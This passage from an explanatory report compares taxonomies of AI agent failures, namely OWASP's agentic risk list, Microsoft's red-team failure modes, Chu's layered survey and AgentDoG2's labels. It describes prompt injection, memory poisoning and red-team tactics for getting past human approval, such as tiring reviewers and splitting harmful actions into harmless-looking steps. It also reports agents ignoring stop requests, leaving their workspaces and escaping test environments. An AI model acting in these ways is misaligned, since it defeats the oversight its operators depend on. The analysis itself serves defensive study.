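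Failures between agents are also hard to classify. Suppose a supplier's agent misreads a contract and sends the firm's agent the wrong price. The firm's agent has no reason to doubt the price, so it records it, and the accountant's agent pays. There was no attacker, and only the supplier's agent misread anything. Agents can also collude, or pass private information into a setting where it doesn't belong.

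The existing classes sort incidents better when there is an attacker. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) describes a compromised agent that claims a role or permissions it doesn't have, and a coordinating agent that accepts the claim. If agents don't have to prove their identity to each other, the system lacks authentication, which is a deployment vulnerability. Microsoft recommends giving each agent cryptographic credentials.

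A model can also understand its instructions and still act against them without outside influence. *AgentDoG2* calls this "loss of control" and includes agents that ignore a request to stop, keep working after using up their budget, or leave their assigned workspace. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, as Reuters reported in December.

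Misoperation is the closest class, but its definition requires a misreading, and an agent can disregard a limit it has understood. This also makes routine failures hard to classify. In the study of coding agents, the most common failure was breaking an instruction or constraint, and the bug reports rarely show whether the agent forgot the instruction, misunderstood it or gave it too little weight. The counterfactual test can rule out a planted instruction as the cause, but it can't distinguish between these three explanations.

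Not every incident without a visible attacker belongs under misoperation. *AgentDoG2* sensibly lets a person labelling a case blame the agent's own reasoning or memory only if the record contains positive evidence of such a failure. Without that evidence, the right label is "unknown", even if the record shows no attack.

### Other ways to divide the risks

Four other schemes classify many of the same risks. OWASP (2025), a non-profit known for its lists of software risks, released a list of the top ten risks for agentic applications in December 2025. Microsoft's red team, which attacks AI systems to test them, added seven failure modes to its list in June 2026. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts 116 papers into a grid of 28 cells. *AgentDoG2* gives each case three separate labels.

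The table shows roughly how they correspond. The Microsoft column covers only the seven additions.

| Class or gap | OWASP | Microsoft | Chu | *AgentDoG2* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Agent goal hijack | Goal hijacking; visual attacks; session context contamination | Tool execution layer, or memory layer if the text persists | Direct and indirect injection; contaminated memory |
| Misoperation | Tool misuse, in part | None | Little, since the grid covers attacks | Reasoning errors; misread authority |
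| Extension supply-chain risk | Supply-chain vulnerabilities | Supply-chain compromise; MCP and plugin abuse | Ecosystem layer | Malicious tools; supply-chain compromise |
| Deployment vulnerability | Identity and privilege abuse; unexpected code execution | Capability disclosure, in part | No single layer | Platform vulnerabilities; confused identities |
| Misuse by the user | No separate entry | None | Excluded | Malicious user instruction |
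| Failures between agents | Cascading failures | Inter-agent trust escalation | Coordination layer | Compromised peer agent |
| Acting against instructions without outside influence | Rogue agents, in part | None | Cognitive and governance layers | Goal drift |

The main advantage of the four classes, shown in the second row, is that they include harm without an attacker, which can destroy a company's data. Apart from *AgentDoG2*, the other schemes barely cover it. The four classes are also few enough for an owner to remember and are a reasonable way to decide whom to ask for a repair.

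OWASP's list works better than the four classes when people from different organisations need common names for risks, such as in a contract or an audit. It also links entries to known cases. For example, it links goal hijacking to the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* mentions systems that collapsed because one agent's false belief spread through a whole workflow. Those failures would be hard to place in the four classes.

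But the entries overlap. Goal hijacking is a way for an attack to start and unexpected code execution is a possible result, so the Cline attack would fall under both. The entry on rogue agents is also narrower than its name suggests. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* defines them as "compromised or malicious agents", which doesn't clearly include an ordinary model that drifts from its task.

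Microsoft's revision is more useful for planning tests because it draws on a year of attacks on deployed systems. Microsoft reports that getting around human approval worked most consistently. Its testers tired people out with requests, or split a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. They also often combined injection with memory poisoning. Many of the most damaging attacks first required details of the agent's tools or safeguards, which the testers often got just by asking.

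Those findings come without numbers. A red team looks for attacks, so it isn't surprising that none of the seven additions concerns an honest mistake. The revision does help with one boundary, because Microsoft counts a malicious instruction in a tool's description as a supply-chain compromise even when no code has changed. This matches the four-class scheme, which puts malicious skills under extension risk.

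#### Where and when an attack takes effect

Chu argues that a designer can't tell from the name of an attack type where to put a control. Two incidents had the same label, "insecure plugin design", in an older OWASP list. In one, an MCP server for email secretly copied messages to an outsider. In the other, a project file led GitHub Copilot to run an attacker's code. Checking where a server came from would help with the first, and isolating what the agent reads and runs would help with the second.

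Chu therefore divides an agent into seven layers: the model, its reasoning, its memory, its tools, its coordination with other agents, the surrounding software ecosystem, and governance. The grid's other axis is the delay between planting an attack and the harm. An attack can take effect at once, later in the same session, in a later session through the agent's memory, or after a delay that doesn't depend on sessions, for example because someone hid it in the model's training data.

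The four classes do not distinguish attacks by how soon they take effect. A planted instruction counts as prompt injection whether it takes effect immediately or after a month in the agent's notes, although only the second case calls for a check on stored notes.

Chu supports the layers with a proposition. If a defence reads only data from one layer, and an attack leaves its traces only in another, then

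P(detection with the defence) = P(detection without it).

This is correct but follows almost directly from the assumptions, since a detector can't react to something it never receives. Real attacks often leave traces in several layers. The Cline attack entered through text that an agent read, but it wouldn't have reached the publishing credentials if the release job hadn't used the shared cache.

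The grid is more convincing as a guide to which research has been neglected. Chu placed the 116 papers in the grid 144 times, since some fit more than one cell. Only nine of these placements (6.3%) concern slow attacks on coordination, the ecosystem or governance. Seven of the 28 cells contain no published defence, and three of those seven contain documented attacks. None of the survey's benchmarks tests the two slower kinds of attack. Chu coded all the papers alone and warns that individual counts could be off by one, but that wouldn't change the overall pattern.

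Even this grid doesn't fit every incident. At Cline, about 20 days passed between the suspicious issue and the unauthorised release. The delay came from a stolen token that nobody had revoked, not from the agent's memory or the model's training.

#### Three labels for one incident

*AgentDoG2* is best suited to recording what happened, because it labels the source of risk, the way the agent failed and the kind of harm separately. The Cline case falls into different classes depending on which of these is considered. Its source would be an instruction planted in a GitHub issue, for which *AgentDoG2* has a specific label. The agent's failure would be running an untrusted script, and the effect on Cline's users would go under harm.

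The 18 sources, 21 failures and 11 kinds of harm allow 4,158 combinations, though many make no sense. That number is manageable for the researchers, who use the labels to train models that check agents' activity automatically, but far too large for someone filling in a form after an incident. The labels also describe what an agent did, so they still can't record the mistake of the employee who deleted the wrong token.

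The invoice firm's owner could apply this idea without using its terms. For each incident, she could record how it began, which weakness let it continue and what she lost, and use the four classes to label only the first two.
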